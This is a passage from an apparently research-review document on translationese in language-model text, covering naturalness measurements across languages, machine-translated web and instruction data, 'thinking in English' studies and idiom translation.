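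In syntax, every model was far from human writing even in English, so unnatural syntax alone is not evidence of translation. The syntactic values are not comparable across languages, because the parsing scheme is more detailed for some than for others.

The direction in which the text differs from native writing is better evidence. Guo and colleagues mapped sentence structures and found that Llama 3.1's Chinese was closer to human English than to native Chinese. They also looked for sequences of parts of speech that are common in both English and Llama's Chinese but rare in native Chinese, counting occurrences per 40,000 sequences.

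| Sequence | Native English | Llama 3.1's Chinese | Native Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 56 | 10 |
| Adjective, "and", adjective ("blue and white") | 37 | 22 | 4 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 22 | 3 |

The researchers picked these sequences because they fit the pattern, so the table does not show how much of Llama's Chinese has an English structure. Llama might also use passives often in any language, which could be checked by counting the same sequence in its English output. Even so, Llama 3.1 was the most natural of the six models in Chinese, so a good overall score does not rule out English influence.

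Qwen's results suggest that a model doesn't necessarily write more naturally in its developer's home language. Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Guo and colleagues expected it to have been trained on more Chinese text than the other models. Qwen1.5 was the least natural model in all three languages, which suggests a general problem with its writing. Qwen2 was close to the best in English and French syntax but second worst in Chinese. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers relied on text generated by other models, but they had no access to the training data.

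Guo and colleagues also found that models wrote less natural Chinese when the instructions were in English than when they were in Chinese. For French, the effect varied from model to model.

French and Chinese both have plenty of digital text. Most smaller languages lack the large native sample and reliable parser that the method needs. Guo and colleagues argue that models should reach a basic level of performance in such languages before anyone measures naturalness.

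### Which Swedish wording a model finds more probable

For Swedish, researchers have tested models on pairs of sentences. Kunz and colleagues took the 600 film subtitles described earlier and compared each machine translation with a more idiomatic version by a native speaker. They recorded which of the two a model found more probable, using the average log probability per token so that longer sentences would not automatically lose:

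mean log probability = (1/*n*) × sum of log *p*(token, given the tokens before it)

This amounts to comparing perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. These pairs resemble minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single respect, but the native speaker sometimes rewrote the whole line.

The table shows how often the human version was more probable, as a range across sixteen models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

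| Human version against | Swedish sentence alone | After the English source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 46.0–58.3% | 32.2–48.7% |
| GPT-5 | 40.3–47.3% | 24.2–36.0% |

Since the sample consists of sentences that OPUS-MT translated awkwardly, a model with a native speaker's preferences should score close to 100%. Only seven of the sixteen models exceeded 50% when given the Swedish sentence alone, and none did when also given the English. The effect was strongest for sentences tagged as direct translations. The best model of each family favoured the OPUS-MT wording in 37–45% of these cases without the English and in 54–71% with it, even with ten preceding lines of dialogue for context.

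The Swedish-only column is closer to ordinary use, because a chatbot answering a Swedish question has no English sentence to follow. In that column, these models do not reliably favor idiomatic Swedish, which is a weaker finding than a strong preference for translationese would be.

The same models handled grammar better. They favoured OPUS-MT's version in only 19–32% of cases where it had left out part of a sentence. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) found a similar split in a version of Llama 3 further trained on Scandinavian text. The model gave the correct sentence a higher probability in 98.6% of pairs where the other sentence had a missing or misplaced word. It favoured idiomatic Swedish over translationese in 82.1% of pairs, and this preference took longer to approach its final level during training.

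That 82.1% comes from 134 pairs in which both sentences had the same length and the idiomatic one was clearly better. On all 967 pairs, the same model reached 48.9%. Kunz attributes part of the difference to length. The translationese sentences in the full set were longer, and longer sentences tend to contain more function words, which are easy to predict. In the subtitles, the human versions were slightly longer, so this bias would more likely have favored the human versions.

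GPT-5's subtitle translations had fewer problems than OPUS-MT's in every category, with the largest improvements in unnatural word choice and missing words. A native speaker judged GPT-5's version to be as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 36 of the 600. Newer models can evidently translate into more idiomatic Swedish, but Kunz and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on translation from English, not on free writing.

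The models gave GPT-5's versions a higher probability than the human ones even more often than they did OPUS-MT's. When the English was present, this tendency generally grew with model size. GPT-5's translations were better, which may explain the tendency. Text written by one language model may also be easier for another to predict, in which case the test partly measures how machine-like a sentence is.

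### Telling translationese from machine style

Language models have a recognizable style in English too. Some of its features are the same ones that translation researchers count:

- In English scientific writing, human text contains more stopwords (very common words, most of them function words) than text that a model has rewritten, according to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). The models also added commas and used fewer brackets. A classifier that relies on function words and punctuation could respond to these habits in any language.
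- In Hindi, model text is longer and more verbose than human text, with more punctuation marks, as *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports. An English-speaking reader of chatbots would recognize the same tendency.
- In Chinese, all the models that Guo and colleagues tested came closer to human vocabulary when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. Part of the lexical gap therefore comes from how the program picks words, and translation has nothing to do with it.

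The comparison with English helps to separate the two. For German, the calculation would be:

excess = (model German − native German) − (model English − native English)

Each term is the percentage of passages that a classifier labels as translated. If a model's style alone caused these labels, the two brackets would be about equal. On the cleaner parliamentary data, native text scored close to zero in both languages, so the gap of 18 to 26 points that Valentini and colleagues found for German is roughly the difference between the brackets. This is the best evidence that these models' German resembles translated text in ways that machine style doesn't explain.

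The calculation assumes that a habit affects both classifiers equally, but Llama's missing Spanish articles show that this assumption is unsafe. A stricter test would use features that differ between native German and native English, such as how often a construction appears. It would check whether the model's German moves towards the English level and whether the model also overuses the construction in English. Guo and colleagues did the first of these checks for Chinese.

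### Norwegian, Icelandic and other smaller languages

For most smaller languages, researchers have measured general quality rather than translationese. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study. Native speakers of 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English, rated answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. On a scale from 1 to 5, fluency averaged 4.01 and tone 3.48. Raters judged fluency by whether an answer was coherent, clear and free of grammatical errors, so a text could score well and still contain much translationese.

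Rating scales can also treat translationese as a minor fault. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) uses a four-point scale for model-written Finnish, in which level 3 covers both phrasing that suggests a literal translation and an occasional wrong inflection. A text full of calques would get the same score as one with a few wrong endings.

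In Icelandic, raters may not separate the two faults either. *SAGA* (2026) describes a training method that corrects agreement errors, such as a plural subject with a singular verb. Icelandic speakers preferred the corrected model's text in 80% of judgements. They rated it more fluent but hardly more grammatical, although the training targeted grammar. Higher fluency ratings therefore do not show that a model's text has become less like English.

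For *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025), published by the Norwegian Language Council (Språkrådet), six experienced language editors read 68,635 words of articles and short stories by ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, the French Le Chat and the Norwegian model NorMistral. The texts were in Bokmål and in Nynorsk, the less widely used of the two written standards of Norwegian. The editors counted 1,453 errors but only 40 anglicisms, less than one per page. Most of the anglicisms were loan translations, such as *å informere fiskeripolitikken*, which copies the English "to inform fisheries policy".

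This count is a minimum because the editors included only clear errors and the worst stylistic faults. They noted many loan translations as "problems" but left them out of the total. In some texts, they found six or seven such problems per 100 words, mostly weak connections between sentences, faulty logic and unidiomatic phrasing. They also marked stock phrases, such as "important component" and "this can include", as typical AI style. Obvious anglicisms were a small part of the texts' faults, and counting errors would not detect a shift in how often common words appear.

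The editors found that all four systems made more errors in Nynorsk (2.3 to 3.4 per 100 words) than in Bokmål (1.3 to 2.2). Some of the Nynorsk errors were Bokmål words, so the influence in those cases came from the larger Norwegian standard, not from English.

Bavarian has a similar relationship to Standard German. *Construction-Based Reduction of Translationese for Low-Resource Languages* (Lin, Thaler and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that translate from German into Bavarian stay close to the German wording. The result may be acceptable in formal settings, where Bavarians themselves speak more standard German, but it lacks constructions that only Bavarian has. One of these repeats the article, as in *a recht a fidel Buam*, literally "a quite a jolly boy". Counting such constructions would be a practical test for translationese in languages without a parser or a large sample of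 native text.

However, the count alone can be misleading. Lin and colleagues trained a model on extra examples of the repeated article, and two native speakers judged its translations better in 103 of 141 sentences. But of the 70 sentences where the model used the construction correctly, the speakers found it out of place in 28, including a technical description of a command prompt.

Suitable judges are hard to find for the smallest languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared language models' scores with native speakers' scores in a test on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir itself, and the last correlation was not statistically significant. A developer who relied on the language models'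 scores could not tell whether a model's Bashkir was improving, or whether its faults came from English, Russian or the model's own style.

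## How English patterns get into model text

The second premise is that the marks of translation in model text come from English. English patterns could enter during pretraining, if many of the Swedish pages in the training data are translations from English. They could enter during instruction tuning, because developers often translate the example requests and answers from English. They could also come from internal processing, if a model handles a Swedish question in a form close to English and produces Swedish only in its last steps. Valentini and colleagues tested the German of Gemini and Llama, but both models had gone through every stage of training, so their output cannot show which of these causes was responsible.

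### Translated pages on the web

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the web exists in several languages. They took sentence pairs that a program had matched across Common Crawl pages and merged those that shared a sentence. If "hello" matched both Spanish *hola* and Portuguese *olá*, all three went into one group. The result contains 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

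Even in large languages, many sentences in the crawls have a counterpart in another language, including 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones. Sentences with counterparts appear in an average of 4.0 languages if they come from the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 if they come from the ten with the least.

Web pages rarely state that a machine translated them, so the researchers inferred it from how the sentences change as the groups get larger.

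| Languages in the group | Estimated translation quality | Length of English sentences (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

A program estimated the quality scores, which fall steadily, as one would expect if machines produced most of the translations into many languages. However, the scores cover only translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The conclusion that machine translation makes up much of the web in small languages assumes that the same pattern holds in those languages.

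The evidence that these texts began in English is more limited. Thompson and colleagues took 100 conversation and opinion sentences from the most widely translated groups and searched the web for them. Most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, tips for new boat owners, and deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so the researchers concluded that people had written the articles in English, probably for advertising revenue, and that others had translated them in bulk. They note that extending this finding to other topics and languages would take more work.

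Two features of the method may exaggerate the amount of machine translation. Common Crawl discovers pages by following links, and sites often link to translated versions of their own pages. The program that matched the sentences also scores machine translations higher than human ones. But the crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made it much easier to produce text in many languages. Kunz expects the share of machine-translated text to grow quickly.

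Wikipedia is another likely source of English patterns, because it supplies a large part of the available text in many small languages. It publishes files of passages translated between its language editions, and 97.9% of the translations to or from English, by file size, are from English. Passages are almost never translated from Hausa, a major language of Nigeria.

About 90% of Hausa Wikipedia pages (51,019 of 56,492) link to a page on the same subject in another language. This does not prove that they are translations, because Wikipedia links articles by subject. An article on the city of Kano that a Hausa speaker wrote from scratch would also link to the English article on the city.

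### Training on 4.8 trillion translated tokens

Some developers now add translated text deliberately. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 155 million English web documents that a quality filter had rated highly into 36 languages. The English documents contained about 100 billion tokens, and the resulting dataset has about 4.8 trillion. The table compares this dataset with HPLT 3.0, a large collection of ordinary web text.

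| Language | Translated tokens (billions) | HPLT 3.0 tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 178.4 | 1.0 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 124.8 | 1.6 |
| Icelandic | 152.1 | 6.1 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 119.7 | 51.2 |
| Swedish | 118.6 | 111.8 |
| German | 112.1 | 609.3 |

A developer who used all of both collections for Icelandic would have 25 translated tokens for every one from the ordinary web.

To test the translated text, Idahl and colleagues trained small models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The tokens came either from the translations or from HPLT 2.0, an earlier version of the web collection, which served as the native-text baseline. They compared average scores on standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations reached the baseline's final score after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the baseline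 needed. At 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher.

These gains are hard to interpret because the translated text came from carefully selected English pages, while the native text came from a different collection with a different filter. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the better source material could explain the whole gain. They also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

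The tests may favor translated text, since developers made many of them by translating English questions. To examine this, Idahl and colleagues found the 20 training documents closest in meaning to each test question. If the translated and native collections covered the subjects equally well, half of these documents would be translations. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 82% of them were translations.

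The researchers obtained different results with tests that Norwegians had written. One test, NorIdiom, asks a model to complete a Norwegian idiom, and another, NRK-Quiz-QA, uses quizzes from the public broadcaster. The researchers trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. Two used text originally written in Norwegian, and two used translations from different systems. The models trained on native text led on both tests throughout training, in Bokmål and in Nynorsk, and also led on the average of all 33 Norwegian tasks. Late in training, the models trained on translations scored higher on two sets of general-knowledge questions that Norwegians had adapted from English.

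Source quality probably doesn't explain the Norwegian result, because the translated text came from the more strictly filtered source and still did worse. The quiz scores probably reflect subject matter, since English web pages contain little about Norwegian television or local history, and even a perfect translation would not add it. The idiom scores are better evidence about wording, because a translator working from English has few occasions to use a Norwegian idiom. But part of the idiom gap may also come from the source, since the quality filter favors factual and formal prose, which contains fewer idioms in any language.

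Japanese models show a similar link between local knowledge and native text. Takase and Honda found that scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of computation spent on Japanese text, while scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose with total computation, whatever the language. On one set of Japanese questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of Japanese scored 52.0, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 35.4.

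The judgements of fluency are mixed. Idahl and colleagues had their models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages, and another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, picked the more fluent continuation. By this measure, all the models trained on translations did at least as well as the native baseline. But with human judges, the native baseline won more comparisons in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and lost only in Bokmål. There were just 482 human judgements, 243 of them for Swedish and 20 for Spanish.

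The human judgments deserve somewhat more weight despite the small numbers, because language models often fail to favor idiomatic Swedish over translationese and may be poor judges of it. The Bokmål result also shows that fluency and knowledge of idioms can differ, since readers found the Bokmål of the models trained on translations more fluent even though those models knew fewer Norwegian idioms.

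All of these comparisons probably understate the effect of translation. The "native" collections come from the ordinary web, so they contain some of the machine-translated pages that Thompson and colleagues describe.

### Do trained models keep traces of the source language?

Researchers have to vary the source language to show that a model has picked up English patterns, because a shortage of Norwegian idioms is not enough to show this. Kunz did so in the study of web text translated into English from 24 languages, whose vocabulary figures appear earlier. Gemma 3 translated all the text. Kunz then trained a separate 125-million-parameter model on the translations from each language, using either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text.

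Kunz then measured each model's perplexity on the translations from the other languages. Translations tended to be more predictable to a model trained on translations from a grammatically similar language, which suggests that the source languages left traces in the text. The correlation between similarity and perplexity was −0.25 for the smaller training sets and −0.23 for the larger ones.

These correlations are weak. Grammatical similarity accounts for about 5 or 6% of the variation, and some of that may reflect subject matter. The text translated from Telugu was full of personal names, and the models that performed best on it were based on Kannada, Tamil and, to a lesser extent, Urdu, whose speakers live in the same region and may write about the same people.

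A grammar test provides stronger evidence, because subject matter should affect it less. Each test item pairs a correct English sentence with a minimally different incorrect one. With 1 gigabyte of training text, the model trained on translations from Swedish gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 74.4% of pairs, compared with 69.0% for the model trained on translations from Javanese. The model trained on native English scored about 75%. Scores rose with the source language's grammatical similarity to English, with a correlation of 0.61. They had no clear relationship with translation quality, so clumsy translation does not explain the pattern. With only 100 megabytes of text, the relationship with grammatical similarity disappeared, and the Swedish-based model scored slightly above the native one.

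The experiment measures traces of Swedish or Tamil in English text, while this section is about traces of English in languages such as Swedish. Kunz chose to study English text because English has good tests. She expects the effects to be stronger in smaller languages, where translation systems are weaker. If so, a model that learned Icelandic mostly from translated English would carry traces of English in particular. This is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it directly.

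### Translated instruction data

Pretraining text is vast and mixed, but instruction data is small and often almost entirely translated. Kunz's study of how models acquire idiomatic Swedish also examined how such instruction data affects them. Besides the 967 pairs of translationese and idiomatic sentences described earlier, she assembled 479 Swedish idioms and paired each with a version containing one wrong word. For example, Swedes compare "apples and pears", so the wrong version has "apples and oranges", as in English. Where no similar foreign idiom existed, the wrong word was a plausible alternative.

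Kunz followed three models. She trained two small ones, with 135 million parameters each, one only on Swedish and the other on Swedish after it had been trained on English. The third was AI Sweden's Llama, the 8-billion-parameter model with further Scandinavian training mentioned earlier.

The Llama model learned idiomatic Swedish slowly. Before any Scandinavian training, it had reached 95% of its final score on sentences with missing or misplaced words. It needed 1,500 training steps to reach 95% for word choice, 3,900 for idioms, and 5,325 for telling translationese from idiomatic Swedish. The small models' scores on translationese levelled off early, at a low level.

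All three models then went through instruction tuning on Swedish translations of English conversations. The table shows how often each model gave the better sentence the higher probability, before and after tuning.

| Test | Small model, Swedish only | Small model, English first | AI Sweden's Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misplaced words | 90.0% → 86.4% | 95.8% → 93.9% | 98.6% → 98.2% |
| Word choice | 77.2% → 72.6% | 85.6% → 80.6% | 90.2% → 87.5% |
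| All 479 idioms | 63.2% → 48.5% | 81.8% → 68.4% | 94.1% → 88.9% |
| Idioms with no exact English or German counterpart | 62.0% → 40.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% | 92.0% → 84.0% |
| Idiomatic Swedish against translationese | 58.2% → 50.0% | 69.4% → 50.0% | 82.1% → 59.7% |

The last row uses the stricter selection of pairs described earlier, 98 for the small models and 134 for Llama. Llama's correct choices fell from 110 to 80. Both small models ended at 50%, the same as guessing. Kunz also found that most of the loss happened early in tuning, so stopping sooner would not have avoided it.

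The translations were not especially bad. For the small models, Kunz had told Gemma, the translating model, to write as naturally as possible, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. A developer who ran the same check might well have approved the data.

The experiment lacks a model tuned on conversations written by Swedes, so it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from translation. Instruction data consists largely of structured, rather formal answers. Many of the idiomatic alternatives are more typical of speech, so tuning on formal Swedish, translated or not, could have made them less probable. Kunz herself suggests that formality contributed.

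The idiom scores also give some reason to doubt that the models moved towards English in particular. Such a shift would probably have caused the greatest losses where the wrong word came from an English idiom, but all three models lost more on the idioms without an exact English or German counterpart. Tuning seems to have weakened their knowledge of Swedish phrases in general. The translationese pairs are better evidence of English influence because their worse versions follow English wording, but there are few of them.

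*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the tuning data and observed the effect on translation, though not on free writing. Expert translators marked unnatural passages in translations by several models. One model translated "cats suffer night blindness" with a Chinese verb for "suffer" that Chinese speakers would not normally use for an illness. This was surprising because the models had been trained on large amounts of natural Chinese.

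The researchers suspected the tuning data was the cause, so they gave the translators 500 samples from a widely used set of translation examples. In 40.4% of the English–Chinese samples and 34.2% of the German–English ones, more than a fifth of the text read like translationese. A model tuned on these examples learns to follow the source closely.

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 on three versions of the examples and had the translators rank the results from 1 (best) to 3.

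| Translations used as training examples | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| The original ones, polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The second row shows that text from a stronger model did not help much by itself. The larger improvement came from removing the literal phrasing. GPT-4's results support this explanation, because the model could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate. Asking it for a natural translation did not reliably help, but when it polished a translation it had already made, the share of documents with substantial translationese fell from 43% to 25%.

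This is the clearest evidence that tuning data can cause literal phrasing, because the researchers changed the data and kept the model the same. It may not fully apply to a chatbot answering a question in Swedish, because the chatbot has no source sentence to follow too closely, as a translator does. Half of the evidence concerns German influence on English, so it supports a general mechanism that could carry over patterns from any source language.

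Translated instruction data remains common. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes a company's attempt to adapt models to Greek. The researchers found almost no instruction data written by Greeks that they could license commercially. One large public collection has millions of translated or template-based Greek examples but only hundreds from human annotators. Their own set had 206,909 conversations after filtering, and they say any set of this size has to rely heavily on translation. They recognize that tuning may pass translationese on to the model, and do not claim to have solved the problem.

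*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the telecommunications company Orange built for Wolof, which about 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. Of the 446,000 training examples, 215,000 came from public datasets translated into Wolof with Google Translate. These examples were longer than the rest and made up 72% of the tokens. Two native speakers rated the linguistic quality of 50 of the translations at an average of 4.78 out of 5, though such ratings can miss translationese.

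The later preference training for Wolof used 233,804 comparisons of answers, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. So this stage could not have taught the models translated Wolof phrasing, but it could still have influenced what kind of answer they give.

Another 182,000 examples were translations between French and Wolof, so a Wolof answer that sounds translated might get its phrasing from French rather than English. A test for English influence would have to distinguish the two.

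### Does a model "think in English"?

The remaining explanation is that a model trained mostly on English might represent every question in a way that resembles English, even when the question and the answer are in Estonian. This explanation does not depend on translated data. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a journalist's description of a machine that "thinks in English" and translates at the last moment, and tests the idea on Llama 2.

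A model of this type works through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version of Llama 2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the text and adds a correction to it:

vector after layer *j* = vector after layer *j* − 1 + correction from layer *j*

After the last layer, the program multiplies the final vector by a table of numbers, which gives a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

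P(token) = e^score(token) / sum of e^score over all tokens

Normally, the model does this only after the last layer. But the vectors have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the same step to an intermediate vector to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens.

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word. In one task, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower"), which the model had to translate as 花. They recorded the probability of 花 and of the English word "flower" at every layer. In other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a sentence. They used 139 Chinese words and ran similar tests in German, French and Russian.

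In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither "flower" nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly and overtook it, with a steep rise in the last five layers. The translation prompt contained no English, so the model had no obvious reason to produce an English word along the way.

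The researchers propose that the middle layers represent concepts that do not belong to any one language. They do not conclude that the model composes its answer in English and then translates it. In their account, the vector for a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because English dominated training, and the logit lens picks up that closeness.

If a model composed a sentence in English and then translated it, its Swedish should follow English word order and copy English constructions. If its concepts are merely closer to English, the effect might be subtler, such as a tendency to choose Swedish words whose meanings match those of English words.

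There are other reasons for caution about the phrase "thinking in English":

- The logit lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. A concept that belonged to no language would still come out as a word in some language, and in a model trained on 90% English, that word is likely to be English.
- The researchers chose words, mostly nouns, that were single tokens in both Chinese and English. This made the readings clear, but it left out words with no simple English equivalent, for which a detour through English would matter most. Single words also reveal nothing about sentence structure.
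- For the gap-filling task, GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers then translated them. The prompts themselves may therefore have contained translationese.
- When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English words rose together. In the other languages, English still came first.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They found that the intermediate layers produced representations close to English for words that carry much of the meaning, before the model arrived at those words in the target language.

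Schut and colleagues also intervened in the processing through activation steering. In this method, researchers compute a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to a property of a text, such as its topic, and add it while the model is writing. Steering worked better with directions computed from English text than with directions computed from text in the language of the conversation. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens provides, because steering works only if the representation affects the output. They conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English.

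English directions may instead work better because they are more precise. A model trained on far more English than Dutch may represent a topic more cleanly in English, even if it doesn't route Dutch sentences through English. Neither study examined whether the resulting text contained more translationese. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) considers whether a model's internal language is related to its task performance, which is separate from how natural its writing is.

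The findings also do little to explain the features that distinguish translations from original text. Schut and colleagues saw the English-like stage in words that carry meaning, but translationese classifiers rely mostly on function words and grammatical sequences. An English-like representation of "flower" does not explain why a model uses the German word *auch* too rarely. Such representations might better explain calques and odd word choices, such as a model using *njuta* for "enjoy" in a sentence about drawing, where Swedes would write *tycker om*.

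Kunz's small Swedish models provide some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. Before instruction tuning, the model that had learned English before Swedish favored idiomatic Swedish over translationese in 69.4% of pairs, compared with 58.2% for the model trained only on Swedish. If learning English first made a model's Swedish phrasing more like English, the first model should have done worse. However, it had also received more training in total, and the test involved choosing between two finished sentences, which is easier than writing one.

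### How to tell the causes apart

One approach is to test the same model after each stage of training. Kunz tested sentence preferences this way and found that AI Sweden's Llama lost much of its preference for idiomatic Swedish during tuning. The next step would be to have the model write freely before and after instruction tuning and count constructions such as *en fånig sak hände*. If the model already overused them before instruction tuning, tuning could not be the only cause.

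To test whether translated instruction data makes a model lose its preference for idiomatic Swedish, researchers could tune two copies of the model on the same requests. One copy would learn from answers written by Swedes, and the other from answers of similar length and formality translated from English. If both copies lost the preference to the same degree, the cause would be tuning in general. A third copy, tuned on answers translated from Finnish, would show whether translation from English has distinct effects.

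For pretraining, the main difficulty is that translated pages differ from native ones in subject as well as wording. Round-trip translation would largely solve this. Researchers could translate native Norwegian pages into English and back, then train one model on the originals and another on the results. Both training sets would cover the same Norwegian towns and television programmes, so differences in the models' writing would come mainly from the translation. Sending the pages through Finnish instead of English would again separate English influence from the effects of translation in general.

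Internal processing is the hardest cause to isolate because doing so requires training data without translations, and translations on the web are not labeled. Books and newspapers printed before machine translation was common, with known translations removed, would be nearly free of them. Researchers could train several models on the same native Swedish text, adding a different amount of native English to each. If English constructions in the models' Swedish became more frequent as the share of English grew, translated data could not explain the increase.

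## Idioms, names and everyday references

Idioms and references are the most visible place to test the third premise, that text with the marks of translation also carries Anglophone norms because it passed through English. A test has to show both that a phrase came from English and that a norm came with it.

### How an idiom gets copied

An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning does not follow from its separate words. A translator has to recognize the expression as a unit, know what it means, and express that meaning in the target language. Two of the film subtitles that Kunz and colleagues collected show how this can go wrong.

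"It's got good bones" describes the structure of a house. The translation system OPUS-MT rendered it word by word in Swedish as *Den har bra ben*. *Ben* means "leg" as well as "bone", and neither suggests a sound building to a Swede. GPT-5 wrote *Den har bra grundförutsättningar* ("it has good basic prerequisites"), which keeps the meaning but loses the image. Kunz and colleagues recommend *Den har bra stomme*, roughly "it has a good frame".

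The second line is "I had an old bone to pick with you". OPUS-MT again translated word for word, and translated "pick" as "choose": *Jag hade ett gammalt ben att välja med dig*. The equivalent Swedish idiom is to have an unplucked goose (*en oplockad gås*) with someone. GPT-5 used a different idiom, *ett horn i sidan* ("a horn in the side"), which is related to the English "thorn in the side". That idiom expresses a lasting dislike, not a matter to settle, and GPT-5 also got the construction wrong. The English wording is easy to recognize in OPUS-MT's version, while GPT-5's reads more like a mistake by someone who half remembers a Swedish idiom.

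Translation researchers have known about the first kind of error for years. Kunz and colleagues report that *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) found that translation models tend to treat an idiom as the sum of its words. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), by Oh, Huang and colleagues, examines how the two readings compete inside a small version of Llama 3.2. The researchers gave the model 245 English idioms in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A next word like "old" or "sick" fits dying, while "angry" fits kicking a container. For each idiom, they added up the probabilities of twenty words of each kind, then disabled parts of the model and measured the change.

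The attention component in the second layer combines information from different words. Disabling it lowered the total for the figurative words by 0.30 and raised the total for the literal ones by 0.16. Beyond the first four layers, disabling parts at the idiom's position made almost no difference. The figurative meaning therefore depends on a few early steps, and the literal meaning stays available along a separate path. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) likewise found attention components that respond to many different idioms. If the early steps fail, as they might with an idiom the model has rarely encountered, only the literal reading remains. This is an inference, because Oh and colleagues tested only English sentences, not translations.

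Automatic quality checks can make the problem worse. Developers use quality estimation programs to score translations without a human version for comparison. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested 21 such programs on English sentences with idioms, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation. For "I started to smell a rat", the literal Spanish version has the speaker smelling an actual rat, while the idiomatic one has a smell of scorching. They calculated:

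preference ratio = average score of literal translations / average score of idiomatic translations

A ratio above 1 means that the program favors literal translations. Most programs favored them, especially the older and smaller ones, and only three consistently favored the idiomatic versions. A developer who filtered translated training data with one of the other programs would tend to keep literal translations of idioms.

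### Imported form and imported evaluation

Some calques import only the form of an English phrase, while others also import a value judgment or an assumption about what is normal in everyday life. One way to tell them apart is to replace the calque with the phrase a native speaker would use. If the passage still conveys the same judgments and assumptions, the calque imported only the form.

The table applies this to four English idioms. The Greek and Italian examples come from the collection by Marmonier and colleagues.

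| English idiom | Target language | Local idiom, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing apples and oranges | Swedish | Comparing apples and pears |
| It's all Greek to me | Greek | They look Chinese to me |
| Once in a blue moon | Italian | Every death of a pope |
| Born with a silver spoon in his mouth | Italian | Born with the shirt on |

Swedes normally say "apples and pears" where English speakers say "apples and oranges". If a Swede writes "apples and oranges" instead, the meaning is the same, and nothing in the phrase expresses an American or British view.

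When a model translates "once in a blue moon" literally into Italian, an English image replaces the Italian one, in which the death of a pope is a familiar measure of a long time. The meaning, "very rarely", stays the same. A literal Greek translation of "It's all Greek to me" is odder, because it makes the reader's own language the standard example of something incomprehensible. It imports an English speaker's standpoint, but hardly a value that a Greek could adopt.

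The English idiom "born with a silver spoon in one's mouth" attributes an easy life to inherited wealth, whereas the Italian "nato con la camicia" ("born with the shirt") describes someone who is lucky. Either idiom fits the sentence "He never had to work hard", and Marmonier and colleagues treat them as equivalents. But a literal Italian copy of the English idiom expresses a judgment about class, where the Italian idiom would only comment on luck.

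Translation can also distort the attitude a phrase expresses without importing an English one. OPUS-MT translated "Poor little thing", said to comfort someone, as *Stackars lilla sak*. Swedish speakers use *sak* ("thing") only for objects, so the phrase can sound flippant or rude, which English speakers don't intend when they say the original.

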